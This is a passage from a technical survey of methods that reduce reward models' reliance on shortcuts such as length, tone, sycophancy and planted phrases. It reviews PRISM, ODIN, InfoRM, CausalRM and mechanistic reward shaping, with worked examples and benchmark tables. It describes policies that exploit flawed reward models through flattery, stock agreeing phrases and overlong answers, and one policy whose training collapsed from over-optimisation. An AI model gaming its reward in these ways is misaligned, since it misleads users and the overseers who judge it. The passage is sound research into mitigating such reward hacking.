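| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, *DynaCF* | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

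The gap between easy and hard pairs narrows from 50 points to 41 for the smaller model and from 41 to 36 for the larger one, so both models still rely heavily on style. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gains 2.6 points and the larger one gains 0.1. *DynaCF* does not report training a policy with either model.

Accuracy depended on when the team computed the weights. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.0% overall accuracy without weights, but only 66.4% with weights computed before training and kept fixed. Computing them once, after the first 5% of training, gave 67.7%. Recomputing them at shorter and shorter intervals gave 70.6%, 71.8% and 72.6%, and the full method reached 73.1%.

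The team's explanation is that a reward model has not learned any shortcuts before training, so an edit's effect on its margins does not show which pairs will teach it shortcuts. The fixed weights then suppress some useful pairs and leave harmful ones at full weight.

The length-only model shows another reason why weights need updating. Suppose an edit shortens each long chosen answer to the length of the rejected one. The margin then falls by the model's weight on length, w, so each of the 80 pairs that favour length counts as 1 − w. The other 20 pairs, which have no such edit, count in full. Training settles where

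w = ln[80 × (1 − w) / 20],

which gives a w of about 0.56. If reliance on length falls below this level, the 80 pairs regain weight and push it back up. Fixed weights cannot adjust in this way. Weights computed when w is 1.39 would cut each of the 80 pairs to a tenth, and a model trained with them would learn to favour short answers, with a w of −0.92.

The example also shows why this kind of reweighting only partly removes the shortcut. When w is 0.56, the model still assigns the longer answer a 64% chance of being better, down from 80%.

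### Weights from a model that cannot use the image

A second model can sometimes isolate a shortcut without any edits. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score answers to questions about images. These models can often pick the better answer from the text alone. In one dataset, POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted, and these details are often irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained without the images ranked 99.5% of held-out POVID pairs correctly.

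A standard reward model, trained on POVID with the images, ranked all the held-out pairs correctly. On RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected errors in models' answers, it ranked only 47.8% correctly. Across three datasets, standard models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two.

To reduce the reliance on text, Li and colleagues train two copies of the model together, one with the images and one without. Each pair's weight in the main model's loss is

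weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss).

If the main model has a loss of 0.3 on a pair, the weight is 0.8 when the text-only model's loss is 1.2 and 0.14 when the text-only loss is 0.05. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs for which the image matters. The developers discard the text-only copy after training, so using the reward model takes no more compute than before.

With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while its accuracy on the training source fell slightly, to 90.2%. The gain on unfamiliar data grew with model size, from 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters to 6.8 at 4 billion and 10.4 at 8 billion. *DynaCF*, tested at two sizes, helped the smaller model more.

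The team also tested best-of-64 on three sets of image questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell gives the standard reward model's score first and the reweighted model's score second.

| Training data | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
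| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

Reweighting improved all nine results. In three of them, selecting answers with the standard reward model had been worse than no selection, and reweighting made selection better than no selection in all three. Some of the other gains are small, and the team did not train a policy on the scores.

The method needs a second model that can detect the shortcut but not the answer's quality. Withholding the image from the second model achieves this. Li and colleagues suggest other restricted models for other shortcuts, and a model that receives only an answer's length would be easy to build. Flattery is harder to isolate, because a model that can recognise it must read the answer and can then also judge its content.

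### Edits that change the content

An edit meant to change only the surface of an answer may also change its meaning. Shortening an answer can remove a useful qualification, and toning down a confident phrase can make a well-supported claim seem doubtful. Srivastava and colleagues give this as a reason for building their ties from unrelated questions, which need no further rewriting. They also tried making ties by paraphrasing an answer and by rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content, but they warn that with either method the content may not stay equal. Still, the content-matched ties gave the best results on reWordBench, so imperfect edits can be useful.

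Automatic checks catch only some mistakes in edited answers. For ordinary conversation, *DynaCF* requires an edited answer to share at least 55% of its tokens with the original. A 50-word answer that loses the word "not" would pass. For maths, the threshold is 85% and the edited answer must keep every number, but this check would still miss a change from "increases" to "decreases".

A bad edit does more harm as a training example than as a way to set an example's weight. If it removes a correct fact and the pair is labeled a tie, training on that pair teaches the reward model to ignore correctness. If the edit is used only to set a weight, the model learns less from a useful comparison. This may be why also training on the edited answers lowered overall accuracy in *DynaCF* from 73.1% to 72.6% or 71.8%, depending on how heavily those pairs were weighted.

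### Shortcuts that the new data miss or create

Edits reduce reliance only on the features they change. The rules in *DynaCF* cover length, formatting, verbosity and tone, so a pair whose chosen answer contains an invented quotation would normally keep its full weight. The variants Kim and colleagues use to detect bias cover only length.

Borrowed answers and ties under unrelated questions cover more features, but they can balance only those that an answer keeps when the prompt changes, such as length. An answer that endorses a user's false claim no longer agrees with the user when the prompt contains no such claim, so these pairs do little to stop a reward model from favouring agreement. Crome's worsened answers could help if the dataset contains questions with false claims and the rewriting model makes some of the answers endorse them.

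Generated pairs can also introduce a new shortcut, as POVID's inserted details did. About half of the training data that Kim and colleagues describe consists of content-divergent pairs, in which the rewritten answer always loses. A reward model could fit those pairs by recognising GPT-4o-mini's rewriting. Crome is less exposed to this problem because its rewritten answers win when the rewriting improves them and lose when it worsens them. *RewardExplainer* mixes its debiasing pairs with an equal number of ordinary comparisons to preserve the reward model's general ability. This would also dilute a new shortcut, but not remove it.

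Developers could adapt the text-only test to check for this before training the reward model. They could train a small model on the generated pairs without the prompts and measure its accuracy on held-out pairs. If that accuracy were much higher than on ordinary pairs without their prompts, the rewriting would probably have left a trace that a reward model could learn.

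## Penalising dependence on named shortcuts during training

Developers can also change the loss instead of the comparisons. They name the shortcuts that worry them, measure those features in every answer, and add a penalty when the reward model's scores depend on them. This avoids the risks of rewriting answers, but the penalty acts only on shortcuts that someone has thought to measure.

PRISM (Preference-based Reward Invariance for Shortcut Mitigation), a method by Ye and colleagues, applies this idea to several shortcuts at once.

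### Invariance

A score is invariant to length if changing only an answer's length does not change the score. Ye and colleagues treat lengthening, shortening and changes of tone as operations on an answer. An ideal reward model would give the same score to every version of an answer that these operations can produce.

To compare two answers regardless of length or tone, the paper averages a kernel, a function that measures how similar two things are, over all versions of both answers. Lengthening one of the answers first doesn't change the average, because the set of possible versions stays the same. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the paper shows how to approximate it by randomly sampling the operations that produce the versions.

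The mathematics assumes that every operation is reversible, like a rotation. Real edits often aren't. For example, nobody can recover a deleted explanation from the shortened answer. In training, however, PRISM uses measured features instead of these operations.

### The features

Length is the number of characters, and lexical diversity is the number of different tokens divided by the total number of tokens. GPT-4o rates answers from 0 to 10 on the other four features, which are sycophancy, creativity, helpfulness and tone (meaning formality).

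The sycophancy prompt tells GPT-4o to rate how much the answer "agrees with or flatters the user". It doesn't include whether the user is right, so an answer that agrees with a correct statement can also get a high rating. If the call to GPT-4o fails, the score instead starts at 5, gains half a point for each word or phrase such as "absolutely" or "I agree", and loses half a point for each one such as "however". An answer that begins "Absolutely not" would therefore gain half a point for sycophancy even though the phrase expresses disagreement.

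These ratings are expensive. The training mixture, from the RLHFlow project, contains about 796,000 comparisons, so rating both answers in each for three qualities would take about 4.8 million calls to GPT-4o, or fewer if any answers repeat. Ye and colleagues list this cost as a limitation, along with the need to know the shortcuts in advance.

### The kernel term adds a small margin

For each feature, PRISM computes the similarity of the chosen and rejected answers as

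similarity = e^(−(difference in the feature)² / width²).

Two answers of the same length have a similarity of 1. If their lengths differ by the width, the similarity is 0.37, and if they differ by twice the width, it is 0.02. A weighted average over the features gives a single number K between 0 and 1. The full loss is

loss = average of −log [1 / (1 + e^(−(m − λ₁K)))] + λ₂ × sum of squared correlations,

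where m is the margin and the last term covers the correlation of the score with each feature. Without the two λ terms, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. Both λs rise from 0.01 to 0.1 during the first half of training and then fall to 0.06.

The first λ term slightly raises the target margin when the two answers have similar measured features. This is sensible because the model can learn about quality from pairs matched in length and tone. But the effect is small, increasing a pair's influence on training by at most about 11%. That influence rises from 0.50 to at most 0.525 at a margin of 0, and from 0.119 to at most 0.130 at a margin of 2.

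The term also can't offset a preference for long answers, because K is the same whether the longer answer won or lost. In the earlier length-only example, if K is 0.5 in every pair and λ₁ is 0.1, the best weight on length rises from 1.39 to 1.42.

Training may shrink the term further. PRISM learns how much each feature counts in K, and the loss is lower when K is lower. The loss therefore rewards giving more weight to the features in which the paired answers differ most, which brings K closer to 0.

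The kernel in the loss also differs from the one in the theory because it measures length, so it changes when an answer gets longer, while the theoretical kernel does not. The loss term subtracts the most from pairs that hardly differ in the spurious features, although Ye and colleagues describe it as subtracting the effect of those features.

### The correlation penalty

If PRISM makes a large difference to shortcut reliance, most of it probably comes from the second λ term, which is the sum of the squared correlations between the score and each feature in a batch of answers. Ye and colleagues report no ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes), so the contribution of each term is unknown.

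The table gives an idea of this penalty's strength, using the earlier example in which length and an estimate of correctness each match 80% of choices. It shows the best weights after adding the correlation penalty for length, assuming that answers vary only within pairs.

| λ₂ | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Correlation of score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.82 |
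| 0.06 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.51 | 1.19 | 0.78 |
| Large enough to force a correlation of zero | 0.97 | −0.35 | 0 |

At the penalty strengths PRISM uses, the model keeps most of its reliance on length, but a much stronger penalty would overcorrect. Length and correctness both tend to match the annotator's choice, so they favour the same answer in 68% of pairs, and even a score based only on correctness has a correlation of 0.36 with length. The model can reach zero correlation only by subtracting points for length, which would make it favour the shorter of two equally correct answers.

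A reward model can also satisfy the penalty while still relying on the shortcut. PRISM computes the correlation across answers to different prompts, but the Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose half of the variation in length comes from the prompts, since some questions call for longer answers, and half from differences between answers to the same prompt. A reward model can add a point for each unit by which an answer exceeds its prompt's average length, and subtract a point for each unit of that average. Its overall correlation with length is then zero, but for any prompt the longer answer still scores higher.

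This subtraction doesn't affect the Bradley-Terry loss, so training may favour it. The scores would still reward a policy for long answers as much as before, because the policy can't choose its prompts. It is not known whether PRISM's models learn this subtraction, but researchers could check by computing the correlation separately for each prompt.

### Helpfulness as a shortcut

Rated helpfulness is an odd feature to penalise because GPT-4o's rating of how "helpful and informative" an answer is comes close to what the reward model should measure. Much of the training data also records judgements of helpfulness, including 115,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The loss penalises this feature like the others, so a reward model whose scores agree more closely with GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings receives a larger penalty.

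The penalty applies to GPT-4o's whole rating, including the part that is right, so the rating's flaws, such as a bias towards confident answers, are only a partial defence of this choice. Using helpfulness only in K would be easier to justify, because K would then give slightly more weight to pairs of similar helpfulness, where the better answer is harder to identify.

The penalty is probably too weak to make the model ignore helpfulness. A correlation of 0.8 between the score and rated helpfulness adds at most 0.064 to the loss, and a model that ignored helpfulness would usually lose more than that in accuracy on the comparisons. But if the penalty is too weak to remove a useful signal, it is also too weak to remove a shortcut, such as length, that predicts the labels equally well.

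### What the generalisation bound covers

The paper proves an upper limit on the trained model's expected loss:

expected loss ≤ best loss in the class + 4LC(1 + √ln(1/δ)) / √N + λ₁LC(2/√k + 2/√g + 2/n) + λ₂LC√(k ln(N/δ) / N).

N is the number of comparisons, L limits how fast the loss can change with the margin, and C limits the size of the reward function. k, g and n describe how finely the method samples the theoretical kernel. The paper uses one symbol for both k and the number of shortcuts. The bound holds with probability 1 − 3δ.

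The proof assumes that the comparisons are samples from one distribution and bounds the loss on that distribution. It doesn't cover a new source where longer answers stop being better, the case that motivates PRISM. It also doesn't show that the two penalties help. Both λ terms increase the bound, so the bound is lowest when both λs are zero and only the Bradley-Terry loss remains.

The theorem also assumes that the reward function belongs to a class of functions built from the kernel. With the practical kernel, every function in that class depends only on the measured features, such as length and sycophancy, which PRISM treats as shortcuts. An 8-billion-parameter language model that reads the whole answer isn't in that class.

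### Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons

On RewardBench, the fairest comparison is with the RLHFlow reward model, which uses the same base model and training mixture as PRISM but was trained in the ordinary way. The table also shows SSRM and GRM, two other methods built on Llama 3 8B. SSRM trains the reward model partly on its own labels, and GRM regularises the network's internal representations.

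| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| SSRM | 98.6% | 65.3% | 88.8% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| GRM | 98.6% | 67.8% | 89.4% | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| PRISM | 98.7% | 68.3% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 87.8% |

PRISM scores 3.1 points higher than the RLHFlow model on RewardBench. More than half of the gain comes from reasoning, where SSRM and GRM improve almost as much without penalising any named feature. The gain may therefore not come from weaker reliance on length or flattery. RewardBench is also a poor test of shortcut reliance, because style often predicts which of its answers is better.

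RM-Bench varies style deliberately, and its hard pairs give the incorrect answer the more elaborate style. All three models below use Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| PRISM | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% |

PRISM has the highest average, but this is weak evidence that it relies less on shortcuts. On hard pairs it does slightly worse than guessing and six points worse than URM. Its accuracy falls by 44 points from easy to hard pairs, compared with 42 for the Skywork model and 31 for URM. The comparison also lacks an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, so it can't show how much PRISM changed accuracy on hard pairs.

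PRISM's printed results are also inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong. Its results for chat, maths, code and safety average 73.1%, while its results for the three difficulty levels average 71.3%. The two averages cover the same pairs and should be equal, as they are for the other two models in the table. The paper gives no error bars, on the grounds that the method is deterministic, so it is unclear whether a lead of about one point would recur in a second training run.

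Better data, together with newer base models, gave the second Skywork series a much larger gain on this benchmark.

### Correlations close to zero

Ye and colleagues also measured how reward models' scores for RM-Bench answers correlate with length, tone and sycophancy. Scores from a Bradley-Terry model built on Llama 3.1 8B correlated strongly with length, and less strongly but still noticeably with tone and sycophancy. PRISM's scores had close to zero correlation with all three.

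This shows that the penalty's effect carries over to new answers. But it is hard to reconcile with the 44-point fall from easy to hard pairs, because a reward model unaffected by style would do equally well on both. PRISM's model may be responding to Markdown, which has no extractor of its own. Or it may still give higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt, while differences between prompts cancel this out in the overall correlation, as in the example above.

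Editing answers would be a more direct test. *RATE*, by Reber, Richardson and colleagues, uses language models to rewrite answers, changing one attribute such as sentiment or complexity, and estimates that attribute's causal effect on the score. A similar test that varied the length of answers to the same prompt could separate the two explanations.

The paper also gives two examples in which PRISM's model and the ordinary model favour different replies. In one, a user asks why people on benefits shouldn't have children. PRISM's model favours a short reply that declines to discuss it, and the ordinary model favours a long answer that accepts the premise. In the other, the ordinary model favours a long answer that begins "Absolutely". The reply PRISM's model favours is shorter and less agreeable in each case, so the examples don't show which feature made the difference.

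### Policies selected or trained with PRISM

Ye and colleagues claim in their abstract that PRISM "reduces the dependency on shortcuts in downstream policy models". To test the policies, they used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts from UltraFeedback. They compared PRISM with ordinary training, ODIN and RRM, which is Liu and colleagues' method of borrowing answers from other prompts.

In one test, each reward model chose the best of eight answers. In the other, the reward models labelled answers sampled from Gemma, and the team trained the policy on those labels with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 then measured the win rate against GPT-4, with and without an adjustment for length, and the average answer length. PRISM gave the highest win rates, with answers of moderate length.

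These results support the claim only for length. None of the three measures detects sycophancy or an overly formal tone, and the appendix doesn't measure these traits in the policies' answers. The win rates can't be used to detect them either, because AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as its judge. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, such judges usually chose the flattering answer, so a flattering policy might even win more often.

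The test also put little optimisation pressure on the reward model. Choosing the best of eight answers moves the policy by at most 1.2 nats, and the paper doesn't test PPO or GRPO, where a policy can keep changing in response to the scores. The prompts also resembled the reward model's training data, because they came from UltraFeedback, which supplied about 43% of the training comparisons. A policy trained for longer on new prompts might exploit shortcuts that this test would miss. For example, Fein and colleagues found that strong reward models still favour overconfident answers, and PRISM has no extractor for expressed confidence.

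### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Reward Hacking*, 2025) penalise a broader kind of dependence. They want their causal reward model to be counterfactually invariant, meaning that an answer would get the same score if its length or another irrelevant feature were different. Checking this directly would require versions of each answer that differ only in that feature, which they regard as too hard to produce, so they use a consequence of invariance instead. Under their causal diagram, an invariant score is statistically independent of the feature, so short and long answers should have the same distribution of scores.

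The team sorts answers into groups by length, or by whichever feature they want to remove, and trains with

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × sum of MMD(scores in group i, scores in group j) over all pairs of groups.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between two groups' averages for any function in a chosen class of smooth functions. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it is stricter than PRISM's penalty. If a reward model favours medium-length answers over both short and long ones, its rewards may have no correlation with length, but its MMD will be above zero. The drawback is that the method has to estimate many distributions at once. Some of the length experiments use 30 groups and batches of 128 pairs, which leaves about nine answers per group on average.

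Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Whether the penalty is appropriate also depends on the causal diagram. If the longer answers in a dataset are usually more correct, a reward model that scores answers only on correctness will still give longer ones higher scores on average, so it will incur the penalty.

A conditional version addresses this problem by applying the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. In the two-signal example, length and correctness are independent within each group, so the conditional penalty is zero exactly when the weight on length is zero, without overcorrecting to −0.35.

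### Tests on policies trained with PPO

For each of four biases, Wang and colleagues trained policies from Llama 3 8B with PPO and measured the bias in the policies' behaviour. Their evidence about policies is therefore more direct than PRISM's, although they planted or strengthened the shortcut in two of the four tests.

To test sycophancy, the team took questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but expresses doubt. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and in front of the rejected one in the rest. After PPO, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one, averaged over three runs.

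The conditional version's advantage fits the explanation above, since the phrase is correlated with answer quality in the training data. But the measure exaggerates the difference. If every answer had the same chance of containing the phrase, 92.7% would correspond to a 99.8% chance and 19.8% to a 96.8% chance. The experiment therefore shows a policy using a stock phrase somewhat less often. It doesn't test agreement with false claims, because the user's suggestion is always correct and the phrase is therefore true whenever it appears.

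**Concepts.** In this test, the policy labels reviews as positive or negative. The team filtered the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. They then measured how much mentioning the concept shifted the policy's labels. The table gives the average size of this bias over three concepts per dataset and the accuracy on reviews that mention the concept.

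| Reward model | Yelp, bias | Yelp, accuracy | IMDB, bias | IMDB, accuracy | Amazon, bias | Amazon, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.9 | 70% | 18.2 | 74% | 9.9 | 67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 3.8 | 98% | 11.7 | 88% | 2.3 | 65% |
| Conditional penalty | 0.6 | 99% | 6.2 | 58% | 1.8 | 82% |

Removing the shortcut greatly improved the policy on Yelp. On IMDB, the conditional penalty gave the lowest bias, but accuracy fell to 58%, close to chance. A policy that guesses at random also has no concept bias, so a low bias score means little without the accuracy. The unconditional penalty did better than the conditional one on IMDB but worse on Amazon, and Wang and colleagues leave explaining this difference to future work.

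**Discrimination.** The team trained reward models on about 35,600 conversations from HH-RLHF that mention demographic terms, with 60 groups defined by age, gender and race. They asked the policies to make decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect of demographic attributes on the decision was 0.171 before PPO. After PPO, it was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Most of the improvement came from questions that indicated race and gender only through a name. The conditional penalty made two of the six results worse. The effect of gender in the name-only questions rose from 0.181 to 0.264, and the effect of age in questions that stated race and gender outright rose from 0.007 to 0.018.

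**Length.** This experiment used comparisons from the Alpaca dataset, with no planted shortcut. Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with the causal penalty, varying the number of length groups, the penalty strength and the KL coefficient. They compared these with 56 policies trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit deduction for length during PPO. They scored each policy by its wins and losses against the starting model. At a given answer length, policies trained with either version of the causal penalty generally scored higher than those trained with the deduction. The deduction is a demanding baseline because it also shortens answers.

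They also had reward models rank 50 answers to the same prompt. As the penalty grew stronger, shorter answers moved up the ranking. Because the answers share a prompt, this shift can't be explained by the model merely lowering its scores for prompts that call for long answers, a possibility that PRISM's correlations leave open.

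## Separating the shortcut from the score, or subtracting it afterwards

PRISM and the causal reward model train a single score and penalise it for depending on a shortcut. Developers can also train a separate score for the shortcut and discard that score after training, or train a reward model as usual and correct its scores afterwards. The last option needs no retraining, so it also works on a reward model that somebody else has released.

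### A separate score for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model with two outputs, or heads, on top of the same language model. One head gives a length score, r_L, and the other gives a quality score, r_Q. The loss is

loss = Bradley-Terry loss on (r_Q + r_L) + λ₁ × (|correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length) + λ₂ × |W_Q · W_L|,

where W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. The λ₁ term makes r_L follow length and keeps r_Q uncorrelated with it. The λ₂ term pushes the two sets of weights towards right angles, so that the heads use different parts of the language model's representation. Both λs are 1. The team also normalises the weights, because a quality head with weights of zero would satisfy both penalties. To train a policy, developers discard r_L and use r_Q alone.

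With the second head, removing length from the quality score raises the Bradley-Terry loss less. In the earlier example with two signals, r_L can take the whole weight of 1.39 on length, so r_Q can leave length out without raising that loss. The training loss also computes the correlations separately for chosen and rejected answers. In the same example, this avoids overcorrecting towards short answers, as the conditional penalty of Wang and colleagues does.

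Chen and colleagues trained the reward model from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 human comparisons. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, while the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But r_Q still ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was longer and only 45.4% when it was shorter, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for an ordinary reward model. If length did not affect the errors, r_Q's two accuracies would be about equal. As with PRISM, scores can be nearly uncorrelated with length across prompts and still tend to be higher for the longer answer to a given prompt.

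The team then trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, an algorithm that needs less compute and compares each sampled answer with the policy's most likely one. GPT-4 judged the policies' answers against the starting model's on 300 open-ended prompts. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, Chen and colleagues compared policies of similar average length. Among policies that averaged at least 210 tokens, close to the starting model's 220, the best ones trained on r_Q did better than the best ones trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the search over settings was larger for the ordinary model and included length penalties and limits on the size of the reward. A stronger KL penalty kept answers short but also lowered the win score. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the ODIN policies, by a margin that grew with length.

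ODIN may not transfer well to other settings, since its policy did poorly in the study by Kim and colleagues.

### Compressing the representation

ODIN works only for a shortcut that developers have thought to measure. InfoRM, a method by Miao and colleagues, does not require them to name one. It puts an information bottleneck between the language model and the score. The reward model converts its representation of an answer into a code made of random numbers, whose averages and spread depend on the answer, and computes the score from that code. In outline, the loss is

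loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × KL(code ‖ standard normal noise).

If the code is pure noise, the KL term is zero but the score is useless. Each detail the code carries about the answer raises the KL term, so training keeps a detail only if it lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by more than that increase.

The bottleneck should make it harder for a reward model to memorise individual comparisons, and so reduce overfitting to the preference data. It is less clear why it should remove a shortcut, because a shortcut also predicts the annotators' choices. In the two-signal example, length and the correctness estimate each match 80% of choices and take one bit per pair to record, so the bottleneck does not favour keeping correctness over length. If annotators rarely checked facts, and the more accurate answer won only 55% of pairs, using accuracy alone would lower the loss by 0.005 nats, while using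 length alone would lower it by 0.193. A strong bottleneck would then discard accuracy first.

### Dividing the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM with a second code. Their reward model, CausalRM, computes the score only from a "causal" code. The "non-causal" code is meant to hold everything that should not affect the score, such as length or flattery. Two additional parts of the network control what goes where. A decoder tries to rebuild the original representation from both codes together, which discourages the reward model from simply losing information. An adversary tries to predict the annotator's choice from the non-causal code, and the rest of the network learns to make it fail. The loss for the rest of the network is

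loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ₁ × KL(causal code) + λ₂ × KL(non-causal code) + λ₃ × rebuilding error − λ₄ × adversary's loss.

This loss does not separate causes from shortcuts, despite the names "causal" and "non-causal". If the longer answer wins 80% of pairs, the adversary can use length to predict choices, so training pushes length out of the non-causal code. The decoder still needs length to rebuild the representation, which favours moving it into the causal code, where it can affect the score.

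CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with a planted shortcut. The team trained reward models on HH-RLHF after adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test set, they added the phrase to 30% of both kinds of answer. This lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 59.2% for an ordinary reward model, from 70.8% to 66.8% for InfoRM and from 72.3% to 70.6% for CausalRM, compared with training and testing without the phrase.

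To judge the size of these falls, suppose the team added the phrase to each test answer independently. Exactly one answer would then have it in 42% of pairs. A reward model that always followed the phrase would get half of those pairs right, and its accuracy would fall by about 9 points. The ordinary model's accuracy fell by 11 points, so it had probably also learned less about content. CausalRM's accuracy fell less than its loss function would lead us to expect, possibly because the noise in the code limits how much the score can depend on any one feature. That would also help InfoRM.

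Yang and colleagues used PPO to train policies for mathematics, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives each reward model's accuracy in ranking pairs and the share of problems its policy solved. GoalRM also changes the representation, by training it to distinguish answers that reach the goal from those that do not.

| Reward model | Pairs, training source | Pairs, other sources | Policy, training source | Policy, other sources |
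|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM's policy solved the most problems, although GoalRM's came within 1.5 points. The other sources are a weak test of unfamiliar tasks, because even the starting model solved more of their problems. In open-ended dialogue, a judge model preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 12.1%, and the rest were ties.

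The policy trained with InfoRM became much worse than the starting model. To look for over-optimisation, the team plotted each reward model's score during training alongside the share of correct answers. With InfoRM, the two diverged sharply. These results come from a competitor's runs of InfoRM, and a badly chosen bottleneck strength might also have caused the collapse.

GoalRM, InfoRM and the ordinary reward model all tended to give lower scores to longer solutions, while CausalRM's average score hardly changed with length. This result covers only chosen answers in mathematics, where length may matter less than in conversation.

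### Removing a direction from a trained reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training, with a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. A reward model's last hidden layer represents an answer as a list of numbers, h. To find the direction in which length changes this list, the team takes wordy and concise correct answers to the same questions and averages h over each group. The difference between the averages, rescaled to a length of 1, is the direction p. The correction is

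corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p,

where p · h measures how far the answer lies along the direction, and α, usually 1, sets the strength.

Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w. The correction subtracts α × (p · h) × (w · p) from this score. For example, if h has two numbers, w is (1, 0.5) and p is (0.6, 0.8), then w · p is 1. With α at 1, the corrected score is the original score minus p · h.

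| Answer | h | Score | p · h | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and concise | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| B: wordy version of A | (3.2, 1.6) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| C: wrong and wordy | (1, 3) | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

For example, answer C has a score of 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, and its p · h is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. Before the correction, the wrong answer C scores higher than the concise correct answer A. After the correction, C comes last, and A and B have the same score because they differ only along p.

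The correction can also reduce the reward for useful qualities. In the same example, suppose that the first number in h measures completeness. Before the correction, raising it by 1 adds 1 to the score. Afterwards, it adds only 0.4, because the wordy answers used to find p were also more complete.

In the experiments, the length direction came from school maths problems. The table shows how much more often each reward model ranked the correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was wordy. A negative figure means wordiness counted against the correct answer.

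| Reward model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 points | +0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The same procedure removed DeBERTa's preference for wordy answers and much of the newer models' preference for concise ones. Most of the gap disappeared in four of the five models, but the Skywork model built on Llama changed little. DeBERTa's accuracy on wordy correct answers fell from 84% to 47%, no better than guessing, because its earlier success there had come from preferring longer answers.

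Removing a direction for hedging worked better. Before the correction, hedging a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a gain of 3.6 points to a loss of 1.8, depending on the model. The correction also preserved a useful part of the preference for direct answers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the Skywork model built on Llama had almost always favoured the direct version of a correct answer over the hedged one. After the correction, it did so in 65% of cases where it could identify the correct answer and 34% where it could not.

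The method needs little data. Fein and colleagues used 500 questions from each of three datasets and 1,172 from a fourth, and tested the corrected models on different questions. On RewardBench 2, the length correction lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the hedging correction left it unchanged. The hedging correction reversed the reward model's choice in 257 cases on that benchmark, and GPT-5.1 rated the newly chosen answers as more uncertain on average, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 2.4 for the answers they replaced.

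A direction found on one kind of question may not work for another. For open-ended prompts, the team therefore computed a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts, without needing to judge their quality. Using the corrected scores to select the best of 64 answers to other prompts gave a higher length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models.

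*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes earlier in the network, on individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with a bias. For length bias, most of these neurons are in the layers that determine which earlier parts of the text the model attends to. Correcting the last hidden layer leaves those layers unchanged.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

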